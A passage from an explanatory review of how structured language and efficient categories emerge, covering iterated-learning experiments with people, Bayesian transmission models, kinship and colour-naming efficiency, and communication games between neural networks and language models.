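In 2015 Simon Kirby, Monica Tamariz, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith replaced the filter with real communication. They found that passing a language to new learners without communication produces what they call "degenerate" languages, in which one word may stand for everything. When the same two people kept communicating and no one new learned from them, they settled on a holistic code, in which each meaning has its own unrelated word. Words with meaningful parts emerged only when there were both new learners and communication. The evidence came from computer simulations and chains of people, as Kirby and Tamariz note in *Cumulative cultural evolution, population structure and the origin of combinatoriality* (2021).

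The 27 alien pictures illustrate why the pressures to be learnable and to communicate clearly both matter. A single word for everything is the easiest language to learn, but a listener would pick the right picture only once in 27 tries on average. With 27 unrelated words, a listener can always pick the right picture, but new learners who hear only 14 of the words can't reconstruct the others. Nine word parts, three each for colour, shape and motion, solve both problems. Two people who only talk to each other and have already memorised their words don't need this solution, because they gain little from a language that would be easier for somebody else to learn.

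Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari (2019) argued that a language can become structured without new generations of learners. They had groups of four people talk about unfamiliar things in changing pairs, and kept adding new things to talk about. Although nobody joined or left, the groups converged on shared, compositional vocabularies. The two studies are compatible if structure arises because people have to cope with words they haven't memorised. New learners always have to do this, and so do people who keep meeting new partners and new things to describe.

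These studies mainly examine the form of words, but a code can have well-organised words for badly organised categories. In Silvey's 2013 game with blended shapes, for instance, partners' categories were uneven and not reliably more alike than strangers'. *The Cultural Evolution of Structured Languages in an Open-Ended, Continuous World* (Carr, Smith and colleagues, 2017) summarises a later experiment in which Silvey used the same shapes but passed the words from one generation to the next. Each generation was a pair who communicated using up to 30 words. Over five generations, the pairs made fewer distinctions and the category systems became easier to learn. The categories also became more convex, meaning that if two shapes belonged to a category, the shapes between them usually did too.

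In *Communication Increases Category Structure and Alignment Only When Combined with Cultural Transmission* (2019), Silvey, Kirby and Smith found that talking to a partner led people in their experiments to simpler and more similar categories only when somebody also had to learn the system from examples. This supports a restricted form of Freyd's thesis that the need to share leads people to such categories.

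### Dividing up triangles

Carr and colleagues used random triangles to avoid giving participants ready-made features. A computer picked three points in a square, joined them and marked one corner with a dot, which allows for about six quadrillion different triangles. Each participant learned labels for 48 triangles and then labelled 96 new ones, and the labels for 48 of these went to the next participant. Participants could not succeed by memorising because none of the triangles in the test had appeared in their training.

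The simplest version had four chains of ten people. Three chains went from 48 words to six or seven, and the fourth ended up calling every triangle *mika*. Where categories remained, they usually depended on the triangle's size and shape, not its position or orientation. The exact boundaries differed from chain to chain.

The researchers then told another 40 people that they could use each word at most three times when labelling the triangles to be passed on. This limit kept the number of words up but, unlike the filter with the alien pictures, it didn't lead to words with meaningful parts. The languages also stayed hard to learn, with the difference between successive participants' labels falling only from 0.80 to 0.66 on the same scale from 0 to 1. Carr and colleagues suggest that one person can easily make parts of words stand for ready-made colours and shapes, but finds this much harder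 when she has to discover the features too. They acknowledge that their limit on repeated words was not quite the same as the earlier filter.

In the last version, each generation was a pair who learned the labels and then used them to communicate. One partner typed a label, and the other had to pick the right triangle out of six. The difference between generations fell to 0.50, and in two of the four chains the words developed recurring parts. In one chain, *piku* tended to mean small or thin, and the three thinnest triangles were all *pikupiku*. But most of the patterns had exceptions, and many participants couldn't explain how their language worked. Later pairs communicated better than earlier ones, but even the best pair got only 46 of 96 triangles right, compared with 16 expected by chance. For things without obvious features, communication and new learners together produced some structure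 but not precise shared categories.

### How much comes from the learners themselves?

Carr and colleagues also asked people who had never seen the labels to rate how similar the triangles were. They too relied mainly on shape and size. So the participants in the chains may have been inclined to group triangles this way before they learned any words.

In 2007 Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved a theorem about inclinations like this. As Kirby explains, they treat learning as a choice among possible languages. Before hearing anything, a learner gives each language *h* a prior probability P(h), which represents whatever biases she brings to the task. After hearing some data *d*, she revises this by Bayes' rule:

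P(h|d) ∝ P(d|h) × P(h)

Here P(d|h) is the probability that a speaker of language *h* would produce the data. Griffiths and Kalish assume that all learners have the same prior, that each learns from one predecessor, and that learners know how speakers of each language produce data. They also assume that a learner chooses each language with its revised probability. If two languages have revised probabilities of 70% and 30%, the learner chooses the first 70% of the time. Under these assumptions, if any language can eventually give way to any other, the probability that a learner late in the chain speaks a given language approaches that language's prior probability, regardless of which language started the chain.

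The core of the proof is short. Suppose that speakers' languages already occur in proportion to the prior. Then the data that learners hear will occur with the overall probabilities P(d) that the prior implies, and the probability that the next learner chooses *h* is

Σ P(h|d) × P(d) = P(h)

where the sum covers all possible data. The next generation's languages therefore have the same distribution as before, and a chain that starts with a different distribution moves towards this one.

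Suppose learners favour a regular language over an irregular one by 60% to 40%, and each learner hears one utterance, which points to the speaker's language 90% of the time. If the first speaker uses the irregular language, the chance of using the regular one is 22% for the first learner, 36% for the second and 45% for the third, and it eventually settles at 60%. In this model, a tighter bottleneck, where each learner hears fewer utterances, speeds up the change but doesn't affect where it settles.

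If human chains work this way, transmission removes the accidental features of the first language until only the learners' own inclinations are left, and it creates no categories of its own. The source of those inclinations is outside the theorem's scope. Kirby uses the prior to represent biology, but adults in a laboratory chain, like Schwartz's students, also bring years of conversation and schooling to the task.

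The conclusion also depends on how learners choose. Suppose they always pick the most probable language. If the utterance in the example points to the right language only 55% of the time, a learner who hears evidence for the irregular language will still choose the regular one, because 0.6 × 0.45 is greater than 0.4 × 0.55. Everyone then ends up with the regular language, even though learners only mildly prefer it. But if the utterance is 90% reliable, learners adopt whatever they hear evidence for, and in the long run both languages are equally common, which hides the learners' bias.

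The theorem also leaves out communication, since no language is lost because a listener misunderstood it. So it can't explain on its own why filtering out ambiguous words led to such different languages among the same kind of participants. The things people talk about matter as well. Carr and colleagues describe an experiment by Amy Perfors and Daniel Navarro in which chains of people learned labels for squares that varied in shade and size. When the squares had an abrupt gap in shade, the languages came to distinguish mainly light from dark, and when the gap was in size, mainly large from small. People's biases and the gaps between things can both favour a category before anyone talks about it. But the triangles had no obvious gap, and different chains drew different boundaries among them, which suggests that those boundaries were partly convention.

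### Populations of networks that speak and listen

Researchers have also adapted iterated learning to neural networks. In 2020 Yi Ren and colleagues reported that compositional languages emerged when networks passed a language from one generation to the next. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues instead trained populations of networks that learn from one another, with every network both speaking and listening.

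In each round, two randomly chosen networks play a referential game. Both receive the same set of objects, such as ten faces, and the speaker sends one of 100 symbols to indicate the target. Each network computes a score s(i, w) for how well symbol *w* fits object *i*. A speaker prefers symbols that fit the target *t* better than they fit the other objects, as measured by

δ(t, w) = s(t, w) − log Σ exp s(i, w)

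where the sum covers every object except the target. The subtracted term is a smooth approximation to the best score among those other objects. A listener picks the object that the symbol fits best. Because a network uses the same scores in both roles, what it learns by listening also changes how it speaks.

After each game, both networks adjust their weights to reduce a quantity called a loss:

- speaker's loss = −R × log π(w)
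- listener's loss = −log p(t) − 0.2 × log π′(w)

R is 1 if the listener chose correctly and 0 if not, and π(w) is the probability the speaker gave to the symbol it sent. The speaker therefore becomes more likely to repeat a symbol that worked, and learns nothing from a failure. In the listener's loss, p(t) is the probability the listener gave to the target, and π′(w) is the probability that it would have sent the same symbol. The listener learns to identify the target from the speaker's symbol and, with a smaller weight, to imitate the speaker's choice of symbols.

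Toquebiau and colleagues trained populations of ten networks on photographs of celebrities, with these average results after two million games:

| Population | Correct choices | Chance that two networks use the same symbol for the same target | Symbols that make up 95% of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 97% | 83% | 36 |
| Without imitation | 99% | 68% | 77 |
| Separate speakers and listeners | 89% | 14% | 62 |

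In the last of these populations, half of the networks only spoke and the other half only listened. They mostly succeeded even though the speakers had no common vocabulary, because the listeners learned every speaker's symbols. When the researchers added imitation, the chance of two speakers using the same symbol rose only from 14% to 19%. So a reward for being understood didn't by itself produce a convention here. Much stronger conventions developed when the networks that had to understand a symbol also had to speak to others later, even in populations of up to 1,000.

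To test whether conventional languages are easier to learn, Toquebiau and colleagues trained populations of 100 networks on colours, varying the weight on imitation. Once a population reached 95% success, they added a new network that only listened. It needed about 10,000 games to reach 95% success when the others had learned without imitation, but fewer than 5,000 when the weight on imitation was 1. The more conventional languages also used fewer symbols, which the researchers give as part of the explanation, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of agreement from the benefit of a small vocabulary. The newcomer also didn't have to teach anyone else, so easily learned languages had no chance to spread over generations.

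The measure of agreement also fails to detect when speakers group faces identically but use different symbols. The symbols that the networks did agree on were not very abstract. Each covered features that tend to occur together. One went with smiling, young and blond faces, among other attributes, and another with male, grey-haired and older ones. The networks did not have to learn to process images from scratch, because they all received their descriptions of the faces from DINOv2, a vision network trained before the game began.

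## Why do languages divide colours and kin in similar ways?

Peoples who have had little or no contact often sort colours and relatives into similar categories. The world's languages use only a tiny fraction of the possible ways to name relatives or divide up the range of colours. Many researchers explain this by efficient communication, the idea that a vocabulary should be easy to learn and remember but still tell a listener enough. Languages can settle at different points between one word for everything, which is easiest to learn, and a separate word for each thing, which is most precise. But on this account they should rarely be more complicated than their precision requires. If so, two peoples who have never met could arrive at similar categories because both need to be understood.

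### Naming relatives

Kemp and Regier (2012), in *Kinship categories across languages reflect general communicative principles*, tested whether such principles explain why languages divide kin in similar ways. They had complete data for 487 languages, covering 56 relatives from grandparents to grandchildren (24 for a female speaker and 32 for a male one). These languages used 410 different systems, out of about 10^55 possible in theory.

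To measure complexity, the researchers counted the rules needed to define every term in a system, starting from basic notions such as "parent" and "female". A mother is a female parent, for example, and a grandmother is the mother of a parent. English needs 15 rules. Northern Paiute, an indigenous language of the western United States, needs 24, partly because men and women use different words for their grandchildren.

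To measure precision, they calculated how much a listener still doesn't know after hearing a term. If a speaker refers to relative *i* with probability p(i), the missing information is

c(i) = −log₂ [p(i) / Σ p(j)]

where the sum covers every relative who shares that term, including *i*. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a woman talks equally often about her two grandmothers, "my grandmother" leaves one bit missing, namely which of them she means. The cost of a whole system is the average of c(i), weighted by how often speakers mention each relative.

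Giving two relatives the same name loses less information on average when people rarely mention them. The average loss is 0.2 bits per reference if each relative accounts for 10% of references, but 0.02 bits if each accounts for 1%. This helps to explain why languages are more likely to have separate words for different siblings than for different siblings of a parent.

Most real systems were near-optimal, meaning few possible systems were better on one measure without being worse on the other. Kemp and Regier also rearranged the real systems, for example by swapping the pattern of names for grandparents with the pattern for grandchildren. The original usually did better than the rearranged version.

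One weakness is that Kemp and Regier used English and German texts to estimate how often people mention each relative, then applied those figures to every language. They argue that some of the pattern should hold everywhere, since everyone has parents but not everyone has children. In a commentary on the study, Levinson (2012) points out that social functions and common descent also shape kinship systems. Two related languages may have inherited the same system, in which case they aren't independent evidence for the theory. The anthropologist who compiled the data had tried to leave out closely related languages with similar systems, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. Kemp and Regier accept that social patterns such as marriage and residence also matter.

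### The information bottleneck

The kinship measure of complexity depends on a list of basic notions that suits only kinship. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, used a more general measure for colour. In their model, a speaker has a meaning M in mind and chooses a word W, and a listener uses the word to work out the state of the world U. A meaning is a set of probabilities over world states, because the speaker may be unsure exactly what she saw. The best vocabulary is the one that minimises

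I(M;W) − β I(W;U)

The letter I stands for mutual information, the average number of bits that one thing tells you about another. For meanings and words it is

I(M;W) = Σ p(m) q(w|m) log₂ [q(w|m) / q(w)]

where p(m) is how often the speaker has meaning *m* in mind, q(w|m) is the probability that she then uses word *w*, q(w) is how often she uses that word overall, and the sum covers every combination of meaning and word. This quantity is the complexity of the vocabulary, or how much detail about the speaker's meaning goes into her choice of word. I(W;U) is its accuracy, or how much the word tells the listener about the world. The number β, which can't be negative, sets how many bits of complexity it is worth paying for one bit of accuracy.

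For example, suppose there are four equally likely meanings and four world states. Meanings 1 and 2 each spread their probability evenly over states 1 and 2, and meanings 3 and 4 spread theirs evenly over states 3 and 4. Here are four possible vocabularies:

| Vocabulary | Complexity in bits | Accuracy in bits | Quantity to minimise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two words, one for meanings 1 and 2 and one for 3 and 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 − β |
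| Two words, one for meanings 1 and 3 and one for 2 and 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Four words, one for each meaning | 2 | 1 | 2 − β |

Before hearing a word, the listener considers all four states equally likely. A word that covers meanings 1 and 2 rules out states 3 and 4, which gives her one bit of information. A word that covers meanings 1 and 3 takes the speaker just as much effort but rules out nothing. With four words, the speaker can also distinguish meaning 1 from meaning 2, but this second bit doesn't help the listener because both meanings describe the same states of the world.

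The best vocabulary has one word for everything when β is below 1 and one word for each pair when β is above 1. A four-word vocabulary is never best. In general, a listener can't learn more about the world from a word than she learns about the speaker's meaning, so complexity is worthwhile only when β is greater than 1. The best vocabularies are abstract in that they drop the distinctions that would give the listener the least information about the world for the complexity they add.

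### Colour names in 111 languages

Zaslavsky and colleagues took most of their data from the World Color Survey and added similar data for American English. *Methodology for using a Bayesian nonparametric model to uncover universal patterns* describes the survey, in which about 24 speakers of each of 110 unwritten languages named 330 colour chips one at a time.

They treated the meaning of a chip as a probability distribution centred on its colour and spreading to similar colours. They measured similarity with CIELAB, a standard model of human colour perception. Neighbouring chips therefore have overlapping meanings, like meanings 1 and 2 in the example. This means one word can cover several neighbouring colours with little loss of accuracy, but the loss is large if the colours are scattered across the range.

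For each language, the researchers found the value of β that brought it closest to the theoretical limit. They then divided the remaining gap in the quantity to minimise by β, so a perfectly efficient language would have a score of 0. The average score was 0.18, compared with 0.70 when they measured complexity by the number of common colour terms, as earlier research had done. The best possible vocabularies also resembled the real ones more closely under the new measure, with an average difference of 0.18 rather than 0.47, where 0 means identical.

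Zaslavsky and colleagues used the naming data to estimate how often people have each colour in mind, which their model needed as an input. This could have made the languages look more efficient than they are. But the researchers checked their results on languages left out of the estimate, and a later study that treated all colours as equally common also found the languages close to the limit.

Raising β alone produces a series of vocabularies in which broad categories split into narrower ones. The order of these splits partly matches the order in which languages are thought to acquire colour terms. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) extends the approach to names for animals and human-made objects, and finds some of the same order in how languages classify animals.

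### Networks under the same test

*Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2021) is the later study that treated colours as equally common. It mainly tested whether neural networks would also develop efficient colour words. In each round of a referential game, a speaker network saw one of the 330 colours and sent one of 1,024 words to a listener network. The listener was also given two colours and had to choose the one the speaker had seen. The speaker had more than enough words to name every colour separately, and the training did not explicitly reward simplicity.

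In 60 successful runs, the networks' vocabularies were about as close to the limit as human languages are. They were also simple, with a complexity of 0.84 to 2.8 bits, which is within the human range. The networks could have won more often with more complex vocabularies. In the version of the game that required the finest distinctions, the best pair of networks was right 95% of the time with a complexity of 2.50 bits. A vocabulary the researchers built with a clustering program allowed perfect play, but its complexity was 5.39 bits.

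The experiment's design may explain part of the efficiency. The networks received the colours as CIELAB coordinates, so their input already reflected how similar colours look to the human eye. The two colours in a round were also always at least a set distance apart, so the networks never had to tell close neighbours apart. Both features favour giving neighbouring colours the same word. They don't explain as well why the networks stopped at such simple vocabularies when more complex ones would have let them win more games.

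Chaabouni and colleagues attributed this simplicity to the channel, which limited the speaker to a single word. To test this, they let some speakers send a blend of several words during training, which made the channel more continuous. The proportions of a blend can carry fine detail, so the speaker is under less pressure to group many colours into one category. After training, every speaker had to use single words. Speakers trained with smoother blends used more complex vocabularies, and those trained with the smoothest blends were also clearly less efficient.

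This resembles Freyd's argument that people's concepts become more categorical because they have to share them through coarse words. Here the networks had no human memory or biology, and loosening the requirement to use discrete words weakened the effect. But the networks had to communicate in every version, so the experiment shows that the kind of channel matters, but not whether communication itself does. Kågebäck, Carlsson and colleagues (2020), in *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication*, had also found near-optimal colour vocabularies in communicating networks, using a different game in which the listener had to reconstruct the colour.

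In *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Tucker (2022) built the trade-off into the training itself, rewarding networks for a combination of utility (success in the task), informativeness and simplicity. Rewarding informativeness helped the networks settle on a code sooner. Penalising complexity gave them vocabularies about as large as those of human languages, and they still did well in the task.

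In *Bridging semantics and pragmatics in information-theoretic emergent communication*, Gualdoni, Tucker and colleagues (2024) applied this method to about 25,000 photographs of everyday scenes. The speaker and the listener saw two objects from the same photograph, such as two baseball players, and the speaker had to indicate one of them. The researchers trained 270 pairs of networks, varying how much weight they gave to three goals: choosing the right object, letting the listener reconstruct the speaker's internal representation of it, and keeping the code simple. They then compared the networks' words with English speakers' names for the same objects. The networks had never seen these names.

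| Goal in training | Correct choices | Difference from English in number of words | Difference from English in how words group objects (0 = identical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choice only | 95% | 559 | 0.84 |
| Reconstruction only | 83% | 1,687 | 0.60 |
| Simplicity only | 58% | 381 | 0.99 |
| Mixture closest to English | 72% | 22 | 0.55 |

Rewarding success alone produced the best players, but their words grouped objects very differently from English words. This is probably because the speaker only has to distinguish the target from the one other object in view, so the code needn't work in other situations. The mixture closest to English gave nearly all its weight to reconstruction (0.98), with 0.015 for simplicity and 0.005 for correct choices. Reconstruction alone matched English groupings about as closely, so the mixture's main advantage was a vocabulary of the right size. Because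 the researchers selected the mixture by its resemblance to English, the result shows that such a mixture exists but leaves open whether communicating networks would arrive at it by themselves.

Toquebiau and colleagues also object that the networks in both Tucker's and Gualdoni's experiments share information about their internal workings. The reconstruction goal, for example, compares the speaker's internal state with the listener's. People can't make this comparison, and can judge whether they have been understood only from what others say and do.

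### Can learning alone make a vocabulary efficient?

Communication may not be the cause of efficient vocabularies if they can develop without anyone needing to be understood. In 2013, Jing Xu and colleagues had people learn made-up colour words and pass them on in 20 chains of 13 generations each. The chains started with random categories, which became more regular and more like those in the World Color Survey. A later analysis found that the categories also became highly efficient, even though the participants never used the words to communicate with a partner.

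Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, repeated the experiment with large language models, which are neural networks trained mainly to predict human text. They first asked 39 models to name colours in English. Many did poorly, though larger models and those trained to follow instructions tended to do better. They then ran the chains with four of the better models. A model was given made-up words paired with colours, written as amounts of red, green and blue, and then labelled all 330 chips. A sample of its answers became the examples for the next generation.

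All four models moved from random categories toward efficient ones in about four generations. Only Gemini 2.0, a Google model since superseded, produced vocabularies across the full range of complexity found in human languages. The others ended up with simpler vocabularies.

Imel and Zaslavsky conclude that the models have a human-like bias towards efficiency and aren't just repeating their training text, since the words were new and the prompts never mentioned colour. But that text probably included these numerical codes for colours many times, alongside human descriptions of the colours. A second experiment, using circles that varied in size and in the angle of a line inside them, suggests that this exposure matters. Gemini did poorly when the circles were described as pairs of numbers, and formed compact categories only when given pictures. Imel and Zaslavsky suggest that, unlike colour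 codes, those numbers have no associations in online text. The bias may therefore come partly from human language, which people developed by communicating. The researchers say that its origin is unclear.

In 2020 Jon Carr, Kenny Smith and colleagues offered a different explanation for efficiency in chains without communication. They used a mathematical model of learning and experiments with people to argue that learners prefer simplicity, which can sometimes make a vocabulary more informative by accident. In the example with four meanings, a learner who starts with words that cut across the pairs may find it simpler to group similar meanings. Accuracy then rises from 0 to 1 bit, although she has no listener to inform. If she keeps simplifying, she will end up with one word for everything. The language models' chains looked somewhat like this. Many first became more complex as they approached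 the limit, then slowly simplified while staying close to it.

Gyevnar, Dagan and colleagues (2022), in *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning*, describe the dispute as partly about timing. Learners might make a language both simple and informative over many generations, or they might only make it simpler while the people who use it keep it informative. In the second case, the vocabulary would collapse without communication.

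Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, tested these possibilities with neural networks. When the networks both communicated and passed their words to new learners, they developed colour vocabularies that were efficient and similar to human ones. Neither communication nor transmission alone produced this result as clearly. This is the best direct evidence against the claim that learning is enough, and it fits the experiments in which people developed structured words only when they had both a listener and new learners. But experiments with networks can only show that the combination is a plausible explanation for people.

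### Perception and the difficulty of being efficient

Human vision might also explain why colour words are similar across languages. *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* reports colour categories in a network that had no listener and had learned only to recognise objects. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* also supports this idea, with evidence from the Hadza, a people of Tanzania. The average participant named only about half of 23 coloured tiles, and each tile received about eight different names across participants. Yet of the groups of tiles to which one person gave the same name, 74% fell entirely within a single colour category found around the world. This is weaker evidence if many groups were small, since two or three similar tiles can easily fall within one category by chance. Still, Hadza speakers seem to group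 colours in similar ways even though they share few words for them.

Perception and communication can both help explain colour naming, because the information bottleneck account starts from human colour perception. Perception determines which colours are similar, and the account groups them by trading off complexity against accuracy. Perception alone doesn't easily explain why languages have different numbers of colour words, since their speakers have much the same eyes. *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals* (2013) suggests that cultural transmission magnifies a bias in perception.

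There is also evidence that people adapt their categories to what they need to talk about. A study of words for snow, whose abstract appears in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, attributes some differences between languages to local needs to talk about snow and ice. Kinship terms are hard to explain by vision, since nobody can see whether a woman is a mother's sister or a father's sister.

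However, almost any tidy vocabulary might count as nearly optimal, and then we would learn little from finding one close to the limit. Researchers can check this by rotating a colour vocabulary, which shifts all its boundaries around the range of hues while keeping their arrangement. Rotation made Gemini's final vocabularies significantly less efficient, but the results for the other three language models were less conclusive, so the efficiency of their vocabularies may be due more to tidiness. The rearranged kinship systems are a similar check, and they usually did worse than the real ones.

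Even a strict standard of efficiency leaves much of the pattern unexplained, because vocabularies at both extremes meet it. Chaabouni and colleagues point out that one word for all colours and a separate word for every colour are both on the theoretical limit, but no known language uses either. Human languages lie on a short stretch near the simple end, where β is between 1 and about 1.14. The networks in the colour game ended up there too, and none of the networks or surveyed languages had just two colour words. When the researchers changed the game so that two words were enough for perfect play, the networks still developed at least three, and the researchers could not explain why.

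## What do neural networks invent when they must communicate?

The networks in the colour game developed vocabularies much like human ones, but they received each colour as coordinates that already reflected human vision. When networks communicate about photographs, or about objects with several properties, they often reach nearly perfect scores with codes that match no human concepts, partly because of the way they learn.

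### How a speaker learns from a listener's choices

In *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input*, Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues (2018) trained a speaker and a listener that shared no weights. The speaker received only the target and sent a message one symbol at a time. At each step it calculated a probability for every symbol and drew one according to those probabilities. The message ended when the speaker drew a stop symbol or the message reached a maximum length. The listener received the message and several candidates, and was most likely to choose the candidate whose representation best matched the message's representation.

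Drawing symbols at random makes training harder. Training normally depends on how a slight change in each weight would affect the error, but a slight change in the speaker's weights only makes a symbol slightly more probable. The message either stays the same or jumps to a different symbol, so the program can trace the listener's error back to the message but not to the speaker's weights.

Lazaridou and colleagues used a reward-based method called REINFORCE to get round this. After each game, the program adjusts the weights to increase

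R × [log p(s₁) + log p(s₂) + … + log p(c)]

R is again 1 for a correct choice and 0 otherwise. The other terms are the probabilities that the speaker assigned to each symbol it sent and that the listener assigned to its choice. Because the whole message gets a single reward, even useless symbols become more likely when the message leads to a correct choice. In many later studies, only the speaker learns from the reward, and the listener learns in the ordinary way.

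The other common method is the Gumbel-Softmax approximation. During training, the speaker sends a blend of symbols, as some speakers in the colour game did, and the share of symbol *i* in the blend is

y(i) = exp[(log π(i) + g(i)) / τ] / Σ exp[(log π(j) + g(j)) / τ]

Here π(i) is the speaker's probability for symbol *i*, g(i) is random noise that replaces the random draw, and the sum covers all symbols *j*. When τ is close to zero, one symbol makes up nearly the whole blend. The symbols' shares change gradually with the speaker's weights, so the program can trace the listener's error back to the speaker.

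### Codes that fit a single game

Lazaridou and colleagues tried two kinds of input. One represented each object, such as a cat or a sofa, as a list of attributes that people had assigned to it, like having a tail or wheels. With messages of up to ten symbols, the listener picked the right object out of five 98.5% of the time for familiar objects and 81.6% for new ones. Messages for about a third of the mammals began with the same two symbols. The listener's accuracy fell to 43% for objects with random combinations of attributes, such as something square, red, furry and metallic, so the code seems to have relied partly on attributes that usually occur together.

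In the other, the networks received pictures of a single coloured shape and had to learn to process them from scratch. The researchers varied the game:

| Game | Different messages | Correct choices on new pictures | What the messages mainly encoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 candidates | 1,068 | 94% | Location |
| 2 candidates | 13 | 93% | No clear property |
| 2 candidates, with the target in a different place for each network | 8 | 86% | Colour |
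| The same, with five colours and five shapes equally common | 5 | 90% | Colour only |

The code in the last game was abstract in one respect, since each message covered objects of one colour whatever their shape or position. Position couldn't identify the target, because the object was in a different place in the listener's picture. The networks didn't develop words for shape, but they hardly needed them. A random distractor has a different colour from the target 80% of the time, and a listener who knows only the colour can guess in the remaining cases and be right half the time, which gives a score of 90%.

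The game also affected what the speaker represented. A simple classifier could identify the shape from the speaker's internal activity 90% of the time in the first game but only 47% in the last, where chance was 20%. Lazaridou and colleagues concluded that the networks' codes were specialised for the particular game, and suggested making networks use one code across different games.

### Communicating about noise

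In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) examined the game in which the sender indicates one of two photographs with a single symbol. A vision network already trained to classify objects first turned each photograph into a list of numbers.

To compare the players' representations, the researchers measured how similar each network's activity was for every pair of photographs, then correlated these similarities across networks. The correlation between sender and receiver reached 0.98, which means the two networks represented the same photographs as alike. Their correlation with the vision network was only 0.33, because their representations had become alike by moving away from the categories in their input. For example, the sender represented two photographs of avocados as dissimilar, although the vision network represented them as similar, and it represented a cabin in a field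 and a telephone as nearly identical.

Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the numbers representing the photographs with random ones. The networks still succeeded 95% of the time, when chance would give 50%. When they swapped which of two random lists was the target, the sender's most probable symbol changed for more than 99% of the pairs. The symbol therefore indicated how the target differed from the other item, as "the brighter one" would. Networks can compare any two lists of numbers this way, even if the lists don't depict anything.

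In a harder version, the sender and receiver saw different photographs of the same two kinds of thing, so comparing fine details would no longer help. Only 19 of 100 training runs succeeded, compared with 96 in the original game. The best pair scored 83% on new photographs and 87% on noise. Bouchacourt and Baroni concluded that these networks hadn't extracted any concept-level information either, but this seems too strong. To score 83%, the pair must have used something that different photographs of beavers have in common, even if it was only the water in the background.

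*Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) cautions that studies using a pretrained vision network can show how a code relates to its input, but not how communication affects perception.

### Why choosing a target allows arbitrary groupings

In *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024) explain mathematically why players can choose the right target with a code like this. They call a code semantically consistent if two things with the same message are, on average, more alike than two things drawn at random. This is a weak requirement, but a code that fails it can hardly express concepts.

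Suppose a speaker has two words for four equally common sticks, which are 1, 2, 9 and 10 cm long. It could use one word for the two short sticks and the other for the two long ones, or it could use one word for the 1 and 9 cm sticks and the other for the 2 and 10 cm sticks.

| How the words group the sticks | Correct choices between two sticks | Average squared error in guessing the length |
|---|---|---|
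| 1 and 2; 9 and 10 | 75% | 0.25 |
| 1 and 9; 2 and 10 | 75% | 16 |

If the target and the distractor are drawn independently, they have different words half the time, and the listener is then certain to be right. The rest of the time it has to guess. What the two sticks have in common makes no difference. With one distractor, the best code is simply the one that minimises

Σ P(m)²

where P(m) is how often the speaker uses message *m*. This is the probability that the target and distractor have the same message, and it depends only on how evenly the speaker uses its messages.

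In a reconstruction game, the listener has to produce a copy of the target without seeing any candidates. Its best guess is the average of everything the message covers, so the best code minimises

Σ P(m) × Var(X | m)

where Var(X | m) is how much the things covered by the message vary. Putting very different things under one message increases the error. Ben Zion and colleagues prove that, if the listener can learn any rule and a consistent code is possible, every optimal code for reconstruction is semantically consistent. An optimal code for choosing the target need not be.

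They also trained networks on both tasks, with 41 candidates in the choice game. On pictures of simple shapes, images with the same message varied 48% less than randomly grouped images after training on reconstruction, but only 18% less after training on choice. On handwritten digits, the figures were 64% and 31%. Networks trained on choice therefore grouped images more loosely but still not arbitrarily, probably because networks tend to respond similarly to similar inputs. Even the untrained speakers in Lazaridou's experiment used somewhat similar messages for similar objects.

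Reconstruction doesn't guarantee concepts either. The proof measures similarity as the distance between inputs, and by that measure pictures of two different animals in the same pose may be closer than two pictures of the same animal. Reconstruction also rewards a speaker for keeping details that abstraction would drop. Still, the proof helps explain why Gualdoni and colleagues found that reconstruction brought networks' words closer to English than rewarding correct choices alone did.

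### When does a code have meaningful parts?

A code can group similar things without having a separate part for each property. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, looked for such parts in a game with 64 objects that combined four colours, four shapes and four styles, such as dotted or solid. The answerer network received an object, and the questioner network had to report two of its properties, such as colour and shape. In each of two rounds, the questioner sent one symbol and the answerer replied with one.

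| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer remembers the first round | Both properties right on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 26% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 39% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 74% |

All three versions reached 100% on the training objects. With 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and used arbitrary pairs of symbols for each object, so the networks had no agreed pair for a new one. With 12 symbols, the answerer had enough to use one for each colour, shape and style, but the questioner named both properties with its first symbol, and the answerer used its two replies together as a code for the 16 possible answers. The same reply could mean different things in different rounds. Bailey and colleagues' survey found that having fewer words than meanings is necessary, but this result shows that it isn't enough.

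Without memory, the answerer couldn't tell the rounds apart, so it had to give the same reply to a given question in both. Four symbols were also just enough for the four values of one property. The questioner began to ask about one property at a time, and each reply had a stable meaning for a given question. These limits ruled out most other successful codes, so the experiment doesn't show that the need to communicate leads networks to a compositional code.

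The small number of objects may also have been a problem. In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) used objects with two to four attributes and 4 to 100 possible values for each. The listener had to give all the values. After training on 90% of the combinations, networks with enough varied input could name the remaining combinations almost perfectly. More variety helped even when the number of training examples stayed the same. If a colour occurs with many shapes, the networks have a cue that colour and shape are separate.

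Yet the codes that generalised well were not always compositional. One of the measures that Chaabouni and colleagues used was positional disentanglement, the average over all message positions of

[I(s; a₁) − I(s; a₂)] / H(s)

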